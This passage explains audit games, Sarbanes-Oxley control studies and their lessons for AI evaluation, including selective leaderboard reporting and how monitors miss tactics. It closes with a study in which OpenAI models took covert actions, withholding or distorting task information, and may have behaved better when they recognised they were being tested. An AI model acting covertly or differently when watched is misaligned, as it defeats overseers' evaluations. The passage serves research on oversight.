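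The decline in audit effort carries over to internal controls, as the game between the manager and the auditor has already shown, but the initial increase doesn't. An enforcer makes the auditor work harder by threatening to expose what she missed, whereas a control that has already operated poses no such threat. Her effort should therefore fall from the start, unless the controls also make her work easier.

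Suppose that, in the same illustration, enforcement stays at 60% and the firms add a control that stops half of all inflated reports before the audit, with no penalty for the manager. The auditor's chance of learning the truth drops from 37% to 10%. Deliberate overstatements that survive the audit fall from 26 to 9. But the control doesn't cover bad years that the accounts wrongly record as good, and the number of these that the auditor fails to correct rises from 38 to 54. The total number of overstated reports barely changes, falling from 64 to 63.

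Patterson, Smith and Tiras (2018), in *The Interrelation between Audit Quality and Managerial Reporting Choices*, find a similar effect when biasing a report becomes harder for a manager, for example because he has to override internal controls. He biases the report less, and the auditor accepts a lower chance of detecting bias. Share prices then respond less to reported earnings, which means that investors find the report less informative even though it contains less bias.

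In these cases, crowding out does harm when the growing check is narrower than the one it displaces. If the control in the illustration also corrected the accounting system's own mistakes, the auditor's withdrawal would matter much less. Ewert and Wagenhofer consider a related case in which the enforcer ignores the auditor's evidence about the real outcome. Enforcement still crowds out auditing, but the owner loses less because the auditor's wider knowledge is less useful. The bonus then falls steadily as enforcement improves, without rising at the end.

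In AI, a regulator that checks only whether a developer followed its own test procedure would be in a similar position to the enforcer. It could find a skipped test, but not a dangerous ability that the procedure could not reveal. If outside evaluators tested models less because of such inspections, they would give up the broader check.

### Legal protection and disclosure rules

Immordino and Pagano (2008), in *Corporate Fraud, Governance and Auditing*, study how much auditing shareholders should buy when the law already limits what a manager can take from the company. They count internal auditors and independent directors as part of auditing. The manager in their model owns some of the shares and wants to keep the company running even when it should close, because he can divert money from it.

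For example, suppose he owns 20% of the shares, staying open loses the company 40 before any diversion, and an auditor would accept a bribe of 8. If the law lets him divert at most 10, his share of the losses outweighs what he could take, so he reports honestly and shareholders need no auditor. If the limit is between 10 and 20, he lies when there is no auditor, but bribing one would cost more than he'd gain from lying, so an auditor is useful. If the limit is above 20, he bribes the auditor, and shareholders are better off not hiring one.

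As legal protection improves from a very low level, the best audit quality jumps up from zero, declines gradually, then drops back to zero. The gradual decline occurs because wrongly keeping the company open costs shareholders less when the manager can divert less. But if penalties make auditors expensive enough to bribe, hiring one is worthwhile even under the weakest protection, and better protection only reduces auditing. Protection against diversion thus substitutes for auditing, while stricter rules for auditors complement it. The published version, *Corporate Fraud, Governance, and Auditing* (Pagano and Immordino, 2012), likewise finds that some national rules replace a company's own governance and others make it more effective.

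In this model, dropping the auditor under strong protection does no harm, because the manager tells the truth and the company stays open only when it should. So a company that spends less on auditing after a legal reform has not necessarily become easier to defraud.

Requiring a company to disclose how effective its internal controls are can weaken those controls. *The Role of Internal Control Disclosure in Financial Reporting Precision* (Deng and Wen, 2020) models a company that privately chooses how much to invest in internal controls, which determine how precise its reports are. Without disclosure, investors have to guess at this precision. A disclosure rule gives the company another way to influence its share price, and the company tends to invest less in the controls. Investors learn more about the controls, but disclosure doesn't make the figures more precise, so with less invested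 in controls, the audited report itself may give them less information.

Regulators can also penalise weak controls directly. *Optimal internal control regulation* (Schantl and Wagenhofer, 2021) finds that the best rule combines a very strict standard for controls with a moderate penalty that applies only if someone has manipulated the accounts. This gives companies a reason to invest in controls and gives managers whose controls are weak another reason not to manipulate the accounts.

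## Company audits under the Sarbanes-Oxley Act

The US Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act in 2002, after accounting scandals at Enron, WorldCom and other large companies. Section 404 of the Act requires companies to assess their internal controls every year and publish the result. Researchers can therefore see which companies reported weak controls, and check whether fraud, errors and auditors' effort vary with the strength of controls as the audit games predict.

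### What Section 404 requires

According to *Evidence on the Audit Risk Model* (Hogan and Wilkins, 2008), Section 404 requires managers to report each year on whether the company's controls over financial reporting work, and requires the outside auditor to examine those controls and give her own opinion. The auditor's requirement took effect for fiscal years ending on or after November 15, 2004, at companies whose publicly held shares were worth at least $75 million. Under Section 302, managers also certify their controls every quarter.

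The auditor's opinion on a company's controls depends on whether she finds a material weakness. The PCAOB's *AS 2201*, the current standard for these audits, defines this as a flaw or combination of flaws in the controls that creates a reasonable possibility that a material misstatement will not be prevented or detected. One material weakness is enough for an adverse opinion, even if the accounts are accurate.

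The standard has changed once in substance. The original version, Auditing Standard No. 2 (AS 2) of 2004, defined a material weakness by a "more than remote" likelihood of a material misstatement, as the legal website FindLaw explained. The current wording, "reasonable possibility", covers the same cases, although it sounds more demanding. The underlying accounting rule grades likelihood as remote, reasonably possible or probable, so anything more than remote is at least reasonably possible.

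The bigger change was in how auditors choose what to test. In a policy statement on AS 2, the PCAOB (2005) urged auditors to tailor their work to the company instead of following checklists. *Auditing Standard No. 5* (AS 5), later renumbered AS 2201, replaced AS 2 for fiscal years ending on or after November 15, 2007. Under AS 5, the auditor works from the top down, starting with the financial statements and company-wide controls, such as the audit committee's oversight, then moving to the accounts where a material misstatement is reasonably possible. She can ignore a control if its failure could not lead to a material misstatement.

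Section 404 also reduced the extra work needed to rely on a company's controls. Auditors could previously skip tests of controls, assume the worst about control risk and do more substantive testing. At companies that need an opinion on their controls, auditors now have to test the controls, and they can use the same tests to justify doing less substantive testing of the accounts.

### How far controls can replace direct tests

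Under AS 2201, evidence that control risk is low "ordinarily" allows the auditor to do less work on the accounts, but the standard gives no formula for how much less. She must always do some substantive work on every relevant assertion, meaning every specific claim in the accounts that could be materially wrong, such as the claim that the recorded inventory exists. Where she has identified a risk of fraud, the PCAOB's AS 2301 requires her to examine individual items, not only compare this year's totals with last year's. She also needs more substantive evidence where managers could more easily override the controls.

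A clean opinion on controls describes them at the end of the year, not throughout the period for which the auditor relies on them, so it does not by itself justify that reliance. A company that repairs a control in September may get a clean opinion in December, although the auditor could not have relied on that control for sales the company recorded in March.

The auditor also cannot infer that a control works just because her substantive tests found no misstatements. If she has not tested the control, she must set control risk at the maximum. In the earlier invoice example, that would mean checking 59 invoices instead of 28.

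The outside auditor may use tests of controls done by the company's internal auditors, who are employees, or by other staff and contractors. Under AS 2201, how much of their work she may use depends on how competent and objective they are, and she may not use the work of anyone who is low in either. The riskier the control, the more of the testing she has to do herself.

The PCAOB's *AU Section 322*, the earlier version of AS 2605, explains how an outside auditor can use the work of a company's internal auditors. To judge their objectivity, she asks whether the head of internal audit reports regularly to the board and who oversees hiring for the post. For small, low-risk items, such as the existence of prepaid assets, she may decide that their work makes her own tests unnecessary. For large items involving high risk or much judgement, such as valuations based on estimates, their work alone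 is never enough. She must also check their work by testing some of the same or similar items and comparing results, and she cannot share responsibility for her opinion with them.

### Why override needs separate tests

A test of controls may miss management override because the control can appear to be working. Suppose a finance director tells staff to create orders and delivery notes for a false invoice. A second employee sees that the documents match the invoice and approves the payment. An auditor who samples 60 payments finds that all 60 were approved, and may conclude that she can check fewer invoices.

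The PCAOB's AS 2401 warns that managers can direct employees to commit fraud, and that several people acting together can give the auditor false evidence that the controls worked. Auditors rarely authenticate documents and are not trained as experts in doing so. The standard therefore requires procedures that address the risk of managers overriding controls, whatever the tests of controls showed.

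First, the auditor must examine journal entries, the records through which a company posts amounts to its accounts. Effective controls over these entries may reduce the number she tests, but she must still select some and look for the evidence behind them. Suspicious signs include entries in rarely used accounts, entries by people who don't normally make them, and round amounts posted at the end of the year with little explanation.

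The auditor must also compare last year's accounting estimates with what actually happened. If managers repeatedly underestimated bad debts, for example, this year's estimate may be biased too. Finally, she must find out the business purpose of large, unusual transactions, partly by reading the underlying documents and checking whether the other party could afford the deal.

### What inspectors found

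The PCAOB inspects audit firms' work and has found auditors relying on controls more than its standards allow. *The PCAOB monitores compliance with Auditing Standard No. 5*, a summary by the Dutch institute of internal auditors (IIA Netherlands), reports many cases in which auditors used other people's tests more than the risk justified. Some of these involved controls over journal entries, where override is a particular danger. In some audits, the auditors did little or nothing to check whether the testers were competent.

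Some auditors also failed to adjust their testing properly when they knew that controls were weak. *The Effective Use of the Audit Risk Model at the Account Level* (Seidel, 2014) quotes a December 2012 PCAOB report on firms that had identified control deficiencies but not properly worked out how to change their substantive tests. In a 2014 controlled experiment, Mauldin and Wolfe found that a significant minority of auditors adjusted their substantive tests incorrectly after discovering a material weakness, according to *Material Weakness Discovery Lag and Misstatement Risk in a Constrained Control Testing Environment* (Calvin, 2017).

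The inspection findings show that these failures happen, but not how often they leave a false figure undetected. Researchers have studied that by comparing companies' disclosed weaknesses with later frauds and corrections.

### Weak controls and later fraud

Experts disagreed about whether better controls would reduce fraud by senior managers. SEC commissioner Harvey Goldschmid argued that strong controls deter it significantly, while the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants warned in 2005 that even effective controls could not be relied on to stop it.

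*Internal Control Weaknesses and Financial Reporting Fraud* (Donelson, Ege and McInnis, 2015), a working paper that became a 2017 journal article, tested the link between the two. It examined 14,093 annual opinions on controls from late 2004 to 2007, of which 1,488 reported at least one material weakness, and looked for frauds that came to light in the three years after each opinion. The 127 fraud cases came from settled shareholder lawsuits and government enforcement actions, and more than 90% named the chief executive or chief financial officer.

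Donelson and colleagues found that, after adjusting for size, losses, complexity and other company characteristics, the chance of a fraud coming to light was 1.24 percentage points higher following an opinion that reported a material weakness. The average across the sample was 1.60%. They also paired 1,406 opinions that reported weaknesses with clean opinions on similar companies. Fraud later came to light after 2.49% of the opinions reporting weaknesses (about 35 cases) and 0.92% of the clean opinions (about 13 cases).

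The relative difference is large, but most revealed frauds followed clean opinions. If each fraud is counted once for every opinion that preceded it by up to three years, there were 225 cases, and only 36 followed a reported weakness. An investor who looked for fraud only at companies with adverse opinions would have missed the other 84%. Some of those companies probably had unreported weaknesses, since Rice and Weber found in 2012 that most companies that later corrected their accounts had not disclosed their existing weaknesses in time.

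Donelson and colleagues considered three explanations for the link between weak controls and fraud. A weak control over one account might let managers falsify that account. Weak company-wide controls, such as too few trained accountants or poor control over journal entries, might make fraud easier anywhere. Dishonest managers might also tolerate poor controls, in which case weak controls would be a sign of dishonest management rather than a cause of fraud.

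The evidence favours the second explanation. Company-wide weaknesses predicted fraud, while weaknesses confined to particular accounts or processes did not. Of 27 frauds already under way when the auditor reported a weakness, only five were in an area reported as weak. If weaknesses were just a sign of bad management, they should also have predicted frauds that started later and lawsuits about misleading statements outside the accounts, but they predicted neither. With so few cases, though, a modest link could have gone unnoticed.

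A reported weakness could also attract investigators, so that more frauds come to light without more being committed. Donelson and colleagues found that only three of the 36 legal complaints mentioned the reported weakness. Removing those three did not change the result, and neither did accounting for unusually high audit fees the following year. They also used a warning score calculated from companies' accounts, which rises with unusual sales growth and with large gaps between profits and cash. It averaged 1.41 at companies with weaknesses and 0.60 at similar companies without them. This suggests that companies with weaknesses did commit more fraud, but the evidence is not conclusive, because weak controls also cause honest errors that make accounts look unusual.

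### Whether auditors make up for weak controls

Hogan and Wilkins argue that a company can have weak controls and still publish proper accounts, because the accounts are a joint product of its managers and its auditor. An auditor who knows that the controls are poor can do more substantive testing and bring audit risk back to where it was.

To see whether auditors do this, they compared 284 companies that disclosed control deficiencies between November 2003 and November 2004 with 6,451 observations from the same industries. They used audit fees from the year before the disclosure to avoid counting the cost of the new Section 404 work. Companies with deficiencies paid about 35% more, after allowing for other differences, and fees rose with the severity of the deficiencies.

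Higher fees suggest more work, but auditors may also charge more for a risky client without doing more work. Earlier studies that counted audit hours found that auditors spent longer on companies with high inherent risk, but not on companies whose controls they relied on less. Those studies predate the scandals and the Act, which may have made auditors more sensitive to weak controls.

Even if auditors do work harder, they may not fully offset weak controls. Seidel tested this account by account, using 22,253 company-years from 2004 to 2009. If auditors fully offset weak controls, a company with a weakness in its revenue controls should be no more likely than others to have misstated its revenue. Seidel counted an account as misstated if the company later published a correction, called a restatement.

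Companies had a control weakness in a specific account in 2,606 company-years, and they later restated that account in 240 of these (9.2%). Where there was no such weakness, the restatement rate was 5.6%. After adjusting for company size, losses, company-wide weaknesses and other factors, Seidel found that the odds of a misstatement were 1.7 to 7.3 times as high with weak controls in most types of account. There was no clear difference for pensions, and accounts for mergers and acquisitions were less likely to be misstated when their controls were weak, perhaps because auditors pay close attention to such large, rare events.

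Seidel then estimated extra effort from how much audit fees exceeded those of similar companies without weaknesses. Only large amounts of extra effort reduced the added risk in revenue, inventory, expenses, taxes and a few other areas. Extra effort made no detectable difference for receivables, leases, share-based pay, derivatives or debt. An auditor can respond to weak controls over routine sales by drawing a larger sample, but a larger sample helps less when the difficulty is valuing a derivative.

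Hogan and Wilkins are right that weak controls need not lead to bad accounts, since more than 90% of the accounts in Seidel's sample from companies with weak controls were never restated. But auditors did not, on average, reduce the risk to the level at other companies. Seidel's data can't show how much worse the accounts would have been without the auditors' extra work.

Seidel's result seems to conflict with that of Donelson and colleagues, who found that weaknesses in specific accounts did not predict fraud. The results probably differ because restatements include honest errors, which tend to occur where controls are weak, while a senior manager can choose where to commit fraud.

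Calvin interprets the link between weaknesses and misstatements differently, suggesting that auditors respond adequately to the weaknesses they know about but discover others too late. An auditor who finds one weakness shortly before a filing deadline may put off looking for more until the next year's audit, and the standards leave this to her judgement.

In a sample of 8,648 company-years from 2004 to 2013, companies with a reported internal control weakness were more likely to report new ones the following year. These new weaknesses were linked to misstatements in the earlier year, which suggests that they already existed then. Among companies that restated their accounts, the misstated area matched a weakness the auditor had reported that year in only 3.5% to 4% of cases, compared with 15% to 23% for weaknesses first reported a year later.

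Calvin's figure of about 96% is a share of misstatements, not of known weaknesses, so it does not support the conclusion that auditors did enough work on known weaknesses about 96% of the time. It shows that few misstatements occurred where the auditor had just reported a problem, but not how often a reported problem led to a misstatement, which Seidel's 9.2% does measure. Part of the risk at companies with weak controls probably comes from auditors discovering the weaknesses late, after relying on the controls, and part from auditors not doing enough work once they stopped relying on them.

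### What the data can show about the models

Some of the audit models' predictions fit these findings. Auditors charge more where controls are weak, as expected if they do less work where controls are strong. But the simple audit risk model and the game-theoretic models both predict this, so the higher fees are not evidence that auditors and managers are responding to each other.

Patterson and Smith's model of the Act predicts less fraud but a higher chance that each fraud goes undetected, which is harder to test because nobody can count the frauds that stay hidden. Suppose that 50 out of 1,000 companies with weak controls commit fraud and half of them are exposed. That gives 25 revealed frauds, close to the rate Donelson and colleagues found. Among 1,000 companies with sound controls, Donelson and colleagues would expect about nine. The controls may have prevented fraud, so that only 18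 companies committed it and half were exposed. Or 50 may still have committed fraud, with only 18% exposed because their auditors trusted the controls and did less testing.

The warning score gives some support to the first explanation, though both may be partly right. If strong controls do lead auditors to miss more, the gap in revealed fraud is larger than the gap in actual fraud. Restatements have the same limitation, because a misstatement that nobody corrects counts as a success for the auditor.

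The studies are even less suited to finding an effect that changes direction as controls improve. In the illustrative audit game, undetected misreporting rises as controls improve, then disappears once they catch half of all false reports. Donelson and colleagues compared only two groups, companies with and without a reported weakness. If most companies without a reported weakness were past the point where misreporting stops, that group would look more honest even if improving controls from poor to mediocre had increased undetected misreporting. Testing for such an effect would require a finer measure of control strength.

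Companies with weak controls also differ in ways that could cause fraud directly. Those in Hogan and Wilkins's sample had a median return on assets of 2.0%, against 4.1% in the comparison group, and had less cash and other liquid assets to cover their short-term debts. That kind of pressure may lead managers both to neglect the controls and to falsify the accounts. Researchers can match companies on profits and size, but not on how much pressure their managers feel. A fairer test would be to examine randomly chosen companies for fraud with equal thoroughness, whatever their auditors had said about the controls.

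## Private testing and selective reporting on a public AI leaderboard

Readers of a public AI leaderboard usually see only a model's score and don't know how many other scores the developer obtained first. By contrast, a company's auditor can ask for the ledger behind a reported figure. In 2025, researchers found that several developers had tested private versions of their models on the best-known leaderboard, which let them publish only the version that scored highest.

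The ranking was Chatbot Arena, now called Arena. A visitor types a prompt, reads answers from two unnamed models and votes for the better one. The site turns these votes into scores with the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical method that allows for the strength of each opponent. If models A and B have scores R_A and R_B, the estimated chance that A wins a vote between them is

1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400))

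A lead of 20 points therefore means winning about 53% of the votes.

### Publishing the best of many versions

In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) examined two million votes on 243 models from 42 developers. They found that a developer could enter several unreleased versions on Arena under anonymous labels, see how each scored, and publish only the one it liked best. From January to March 2025, they counted 10 private versions from Google and 27 from Meta, which was about to release its Llama 4 models. Another 16 Meta versions were on Arena's separate ranking for image understanding. They found none from academic laboratories. These counts come from a sample of votes collected from the website, so the true numbers may be higher.

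The version of Llama 4 Maverick on the leaderboard was also not the one that Meta released to the public. Arena's operators said Meta should have made it clearer that it had customised this version to appeal to human voters (quoted in Willison, 2025). Yann LeCun, Meta's departing chief AI scientist, later told the Financial Times that the Llama 4 "results were fudged a little bit" and that the team had used different models for different benchmarks, according to The Decoder's *You certainly don't tell a researcher like me what to do*.

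Singh and colleagues could not see the scores of Meta's private versions, so they ran an experiment. They entered the same model twice under different labels, and it scored 1052 and 1069, with four other models ranked between the two results. They then entered two different versions of a larger model, which scored 1059 and 1097, with nine models in between. A developer that published only the higher score would have gained several places each time, even in the first case, where both entries were the same model.

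They also simulated the gain from testing more versions, but they report it inconsistently, as about 100 points from 10 versions in one place and about 50 points from 20 in another.

### What the operators dispute

In its reply, Arena put the gain at about 11 points for a developer that tests 50 versions with 3,000 votes, and said that it shrinks towards zero as new votes arrive. The operators' technical note, *Feedback on Figure 7*, explains much of the disagreement. The version with the highest score may be better than the others, or it may have been lucky with its voters. The operators consider the gain from choosing a better version legitimate, since a benchmark should help people find the best model. Their 11-point estimate covers only the gain from luck, while the simulation by Singh and colleagues also let the versions differ in quality.

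Arena also pointed out that the margins of error of the two identical entries overlapped. They did, so the experiment doesn't show a fault in the scoring. But a developer that tests several entries and publishes only the best score benefits from this random variation.

The two sides also disagree about access. Singh and colleagues, several of whom work at Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard, describe an unstated policy that favoured a few large companies. The operators say that their rules on testing unreleased models had been public since March 2024, that any developer could use the service, and that Cohere had tested nine models in early 2025. But they also promised to state explicitly that developers may test several versions. Readers of the earlier rules could therefore have assumed that a published score came from a single test.

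### How much luck adds to the best score

Suppose all the versions are equally good and each score has an independent, normally distributed error with standard error s. A single score is then right on average, but the highest of several is too high on average. The table shows the average overstatement for two values of s. If Singh and colleagues' margins of about 21 points are 95% intervals, s is about 11. An s of 5 roughly reproduces the operators' estimate.

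| Versions tested | Average overstatement | Points if s = 5 | Points if s = 11 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.56s | 3 | 6 |
| 10 | 1.54s | 8 | 17 |
| 27 | 2.00s | 10 | 22 |
| 50 | 2.25s | 11 | 25 |

Most of the gain comes from the first few versions, and going from 10 to 27 adds less than half a standard error. Quadrupling the votes on each version would halve the overstatement, because s is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of votes. That is a larger reduction than cutting the number of versions from 27 to 10 would give. A gain of 11 or 22 points would not turn a poor model into a good one, but it can decide which of several closely matched models ranks first.

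The calculation assumes that the versions' errors are independent. On a benchmark with a fixed set of questions, similar versions tend to get the same questions right, so their errors are correlated. If the correlation between any two versions' errors is ρ, the overstatement is multiplied by √(1 − ρ). With a correlation of 0.5, the best of 27 scores is too high by 1.4s instead of 2s. In *How Sensitive Are LLM Leaderboard Claims to Hidden Model Selection?*, Yang and Chen (2026) estimated that the correlation is close to zero on Arena, where different versions face different prompts and voters. Hidden testing therefore inflates scores more on Arena than on a fixed benchmark with the same standard error.

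Outsiders don't know how many hidden versions a developer tested or how correlated those versions are. Yang and Chen therefore calculate how many there could be before a published lead stops being statistically convincing. On an early edition of the Open LLM Leaderboard, which scores models on fixed benchmarks, the top model led by 2.61 standard errors. If every pair of hidden versions had a correlation of at least 0.56, this lead would remain convincing with up to 17 versions. Allowing for uncertainty in the other inputs lowers the limit to eight. Of the 394 gaps between neighbouring models on that leaderboard, 391 were too small to be statistically convincing even if nobody had tested hidden versions.

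### Why a second score is not enough

An outsider who sees one score cannot tell whether it came from a single test or was selected from 27. Because people really cast the votes behind the score, recounting them and rerunning the calculation would reveal no error.

Retesting the published model on new votes gives a better estimate of its quality, but poor evidence of whether the developer reported selectively. If the developer published the highest scorer of 27 equally good versions, the new score should be about two standard errors lower on average. But if the new test has as many votes as the original, a score reported without selection will also drop by at least that much about 8% of the time. On a fixed benchmark, rerunning the same questions may not correct the score, because a model that happened to do well on them will do well again.

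Outsiders often have no second score to compare with a published one. In *Evaluation Cards*, Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026) collected about 100,000 published results for 5,816 models and found that 98.2% of the combinations of model and benchmark had results from only one party. Developers' reports also left out more of the settings needed to repeat a test than outsiders' reports did.

Arena now relies mainly on new votes to correct overstated scores. It first proposed marking a score as provisional until 2,000 new votes had arrived after release, but only if the developer had tested more than ten models in parallel. In September 2025, Arena, then called LMArena, dropped the ten-model condition (LMArena, 2025). Under that policy, any model tested anonymously before its release has a "preliminary" score until "enough" new votes arrive, but the policy doesn't specify how many. If the old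 votes still count, an equal number of new ones only halves the overstatement.

The rules are also meant to prevent a repeat of the Llama 4 substitution. Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026) requires a developer that lists a model shortly before its public release to confirm in writing that the listed and released models are identical. Arena removes the model if it finds a difference. Developers can't stop a test of a public model once it has started.

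Arena's current policy, *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, still lets developers test several unreleased versions, receive the results privately and withdraw a version before its test is complete. It doesn't require anyone to publish how many versions a developer tried. Singh and colleagues had recommended setting a public limit, such as three versions at a time, and permanently publishing every score.

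New votes remove luck from a score, but they don't show whether a developer has adapted a model to the leaderboard. A version that pleases Arena's voters will keep pleasing them, even if it is no better at other work. Private testing makes such adaptation easier, because Arena gives developers conversation data from the tests. When Singh and colleagues tested three private versions instead of one, the share of prompts they could collect rose from 5.9% to 19.4%.

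### Misreporting in a series of reports

Arena's readers see one score for each model, but regulators often receive a series of reports, which gives a company other ways to be selective. Burnat and Davidson (2026), in *A benchmark for strategic auditee gaming under continuous compliance monitoring*, simulated a company that files 12 reports and an auditor who checks some of them. They did this with the European Union's rules for online platforms and high-risk AI systems in mind.

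In each period, the company reports a rate and the number of cases behind it. When the auditor checks a report, she learns the true rate and flags the report if

|reported rate − true rate| > ε + 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n)

where p is the reported rate, n is the number of cases and ε is any extra tolerance that the regulator allows. The square-root term is the standard error of a rate based on n cases, so the rule excuses differences that chance could plausibly explain.

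Suppose an AI developer reports that its safeguards blocked 40% of test attacks, when the true figure is 35%, and that ε is zero. With 1,000 test attacks, the margin is 3.0 percentage points and the auditor flags the report. With 100 attacks, the margin is 9.6 points and the same overstatement passes. The developer can hide this five-point overstatement by running any number of attacks below 369. Burnat and Davidson call this a granularity failure, and it can happen even if the auditor checks every report.

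The other failure, coverage failure, occurs when the company misreports only in periods that the auditor doesn't check, so the size of the sample doesn't affect detection. The table shows when the auditor first flags a five-point overstatement under each of four audit policies.

| Audit policy | Company overstates every report | Company overstates only when it expects no audit | Company overstates and cuts its sample from 1,000 to 100 |
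|---|---|---|---|
| Every third report | First audit | Never | Never |
| Every third report, with a minimum sample of 500 | First audit | Never | First audit |
| Every fourth report at first, then every report after a gap of more than four points | First audit | Never | Never |
| Four random reports, on a secret schedule | First audit | In every simulation | Not tested |

The minimum sample size stops the company from using a small sample to avoid detection, but it also flags an honest company that has few cases to report. Even with a sample of 500, the margin of error at a reported rate of 40% can hide an overstatement of up to 4.3 points.

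Escalation is the policy of auditing every report after a suspicious gap. It helps against a company that always overstates, leaving four overstated reports unaudited, compared with eight under the regular schedule. When the company cuts its sample, the auditor notices the gap and audits every later report, but the margin is too wide for the auditor to flag any of them. If the company is honest whenever it expects an audit, escalation never starts, and the policy does worse than the regular schedule because it begins with only two planned audits instead of four.

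A random schedule gives no protection if the company knows the dates. When Burnat and Davidson kept the dates secret, a company that tried to guess them was caught in all 30 simulations. The chance of guessing all four dates correctly is 1 in 495. This agrees with the earlier audit game, where managers should know how much the auditor tests but not which reports she will choose. Combining a secret schedule with a minimum sample should address both failures, although Burnat and Davidson did not test the combination.

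The simulation also includes a company that calculates its rate in five defensible ways and reports the highest. If each estimate has a standard error of four points, the best-of-five calculation gives an average overstatement of 4.7 points, close to the 4.5 points in the simulation under regular audits. The auditor usually catches this company within a few audits, because the definitions produce rates that differ by more than the allowed margin.

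The auditor does less well if the company instead repeats one test and reports the best result. The rule flags an honest result 5% of the time, but it would flag the best of 10 independent results only 22% of the time and the best of 27 about half the time. Even knowing the true rate, she would miss many such selections in a single check.

All these data are synthetic. Burnat and Davidson chose values that would make the tactics work, and gave the auditor perfect knowledge of the true rate. The company has no profits or penalties to weigh and doesn't change its tactics after the auditor catches it. The results show which rules fail against which tactics, but not how often real companies use those tactics.

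### Records an evaluator needs

Before relying on a developer's reported result, an evaluator needs a log of every run of the test, including failed and abandoned ones. Each entry should give the exact model version, date, settings, number of cases and score. If the log shows 27 scores, the evaluator can work out how much of the best one might be due to luck. Knowing only that the developer ran 27 tests is less useful, because the calculation also depends on how closely the versions' scores are correlated.

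The evaluator also needs a record, made before the results came in, of which versions the developer planned to compare and which measure it planned to report. Yang and Chen recommend that leaderboards ask for this record along with the number of candidates. Without it, a developer could keep creating versions until one did well, or change the definition of success after seeing the results. They also suggest confirming the winner on data that was not used to choose it.

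The log may still leave out some runs. The evaluator can find these only by starting from a different record, such as the developer's computing bills or job records. If the developer left one run in ten out of the log, checking 29 randomly chosen computing jobs against it would have a 95% chance of finding at least one missing run. Written answers to a questionnaire, such as those METR has collected from developers, can't provide this check.

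To rule out a substitution like the one with Llama 4, the evaluator needs proof that the tested and released models are the same. A digital fingerprint of the model's files is stronger evidence than the written confirmation that Arena accepts.

When a developer reports repeatedly, it should keep the underlying data for every period and explain any fall in the number of cases. The evaluator can then choose which past periods to check after the reports are filed, so the developer can't report honestly for only those periods.

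## Training on internal tests and what outside testers then see

Outside testers may find a smaller share of a model's remaining faults after the developer fixes the ones its own tests revealed, as in the earlier example of 80 plain and 20 subtle faults. These fixes also change what outside testers can conclude when they find no faults.

In this invented example, a model has 100 faults. An outside test finds each of the 90 easy ones with probability 0.5 and each of the 10 hard ones with probability 0.05. The table shows what outside testers can expect to find if the developer tests the model first and removes some of the faults.

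| Faults the developer removes first | Faults left | Faults outsiders expect to find | Share found | Chance that outsiders find nothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 45.5 | 45.5% | Almost 0% |
| 90% of the easy ones, 10% of the hard ones | 18 | 5.0 | 27.5% | 0.1% |
| All of the easy ones, 10% of the hard ones | 9 | 0.5 | 5% | 63% |

The model improves at each step, and far fewer faults remain after both rounds of testing (about 9 in the last row, compared with 55 in the first). But a clean result from outside testers becomes much weaker evidence that the model has no faults. Suppose an evaluator thinks a model is equally likely to have no faults or nine hard ones. If her test finds nothing, the probability of the nine hard faults falls only from 50% to 39%. If the nine faults were easy to find, the same result would lower it to 0.2%.

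The evaluator therefore needs to know what the developer has already fixed before she can interpret her own result.

### Repeating a test or changing the method

Software engineers studied this problem long before AI evaluators did. Littlewood, Popov and colleagues (2000), in *Modelling the effects of combining diverse software fault detection techniques*, give each fault its own probability of escaping a given method, which they treat as the fault's difficulty for that method. Call this probability m_A for method A and m_B for method B. If the two methods work independently on any particular fault, the chance that both miss a randomly chosen fault is

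(average of m_A) × (average of m_B) + Cov(m_A, m_B)

The last term is the covariance, which is positive when faults that are hard for one method to find tend to be hard for the other. When an outsider repeats the developer's own method, the covariance becomes the variance of m_A, which can't be negative and is zero only if every fault is equally hard to find. A second run of the same method therefore does worse than its average success rate alone would suggest.

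In the example, the first run finds 45.5% of the faults. The second finds 42% of the rest, and the third finds 37% of what remains after that. The percentage falls because each run leaves a larger proportion of hard faults. Littlewood and colleagues explain that a missed fault was probably a difficult one, so the same method will probably miss it again.

A negative covariance has the opposite effect. For example, a second outside method might find each hard fault with probability 0.5 and each easy one with probability 0.05.

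| Faults the developer removes first | Share found by the original outside method | Share found by the opposite method |
|---|---|---|
| None | 45.5% | 9.5% |
| 90% of the easy ones, 10% of the hard ones | 27.5% | 27.5% |
| All of the easy ones, 10% of the hard ones | 5% | 50% |

The opposite method looks nearly useless on the untested model, but after thorough internal testing it finds ten times as many faults as the original method. So better internal testing makes outside detection worse when outside evaluators share the developer's blind spots, and can make it better when they don't. An evaluator who chooses a method by trying it on untested models may choose the wrong one.

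Mozilla's experience with its Firefox browser fits this account. In Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026), the Mozilla engineer Brian Grinstead describes a year of searching Firefox for security flaws with successive Claude models from Anthropic, an AI developer. Each round left fewer and subtler bugs. Claude Mythos 5.2, released in November 2026, still roughly doubled the discovery figures of its predecessor, Mythos 5.1, because its improvement at finding bugs more than offset the greater difficulty of those that remained.

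A method that finds many trivial faults may do little for safety, so as well as counting faults, Littlewood and colleagues weight each one by how often it makes the program fail. They reach similar results. They also assume that every detected fault is removed. That is reasonable for code, which an engineer can rewrite, but a developer usually corrects a model by training it on examples. The model may learn to behave well in general, or only in situations that resemble the examples.

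### Training against covert behaviour

OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception, studied such training in *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (Schoen and colleagues, September 2025). They wanted to reduce covert actions, in which a model deliberately withholds or distorts information that matters to its task. They trained two OpenAI models, o3 and o4-mini, to reason about written principles against such behaviour before acting, and measured covert actions in 26 evaluations that differed from the training material.

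The rate fell from 13% to 0.4% for o3 and from 8.7% to 0.3% for o4-mini. But the trained models also showed more evaluation awareness: they more often recognised that they were probably being tested. The training may therefore have partly taught them to behave well when they think they are in a test.

Schoen and colleagues tested whether awareness of being tested affected what the models did. The models acted covertly less often when they treated the situation as a test in their reasoning than when they did not. The researchers concluded that they could not rule out that this awareness partly caused the fall in covert actions.

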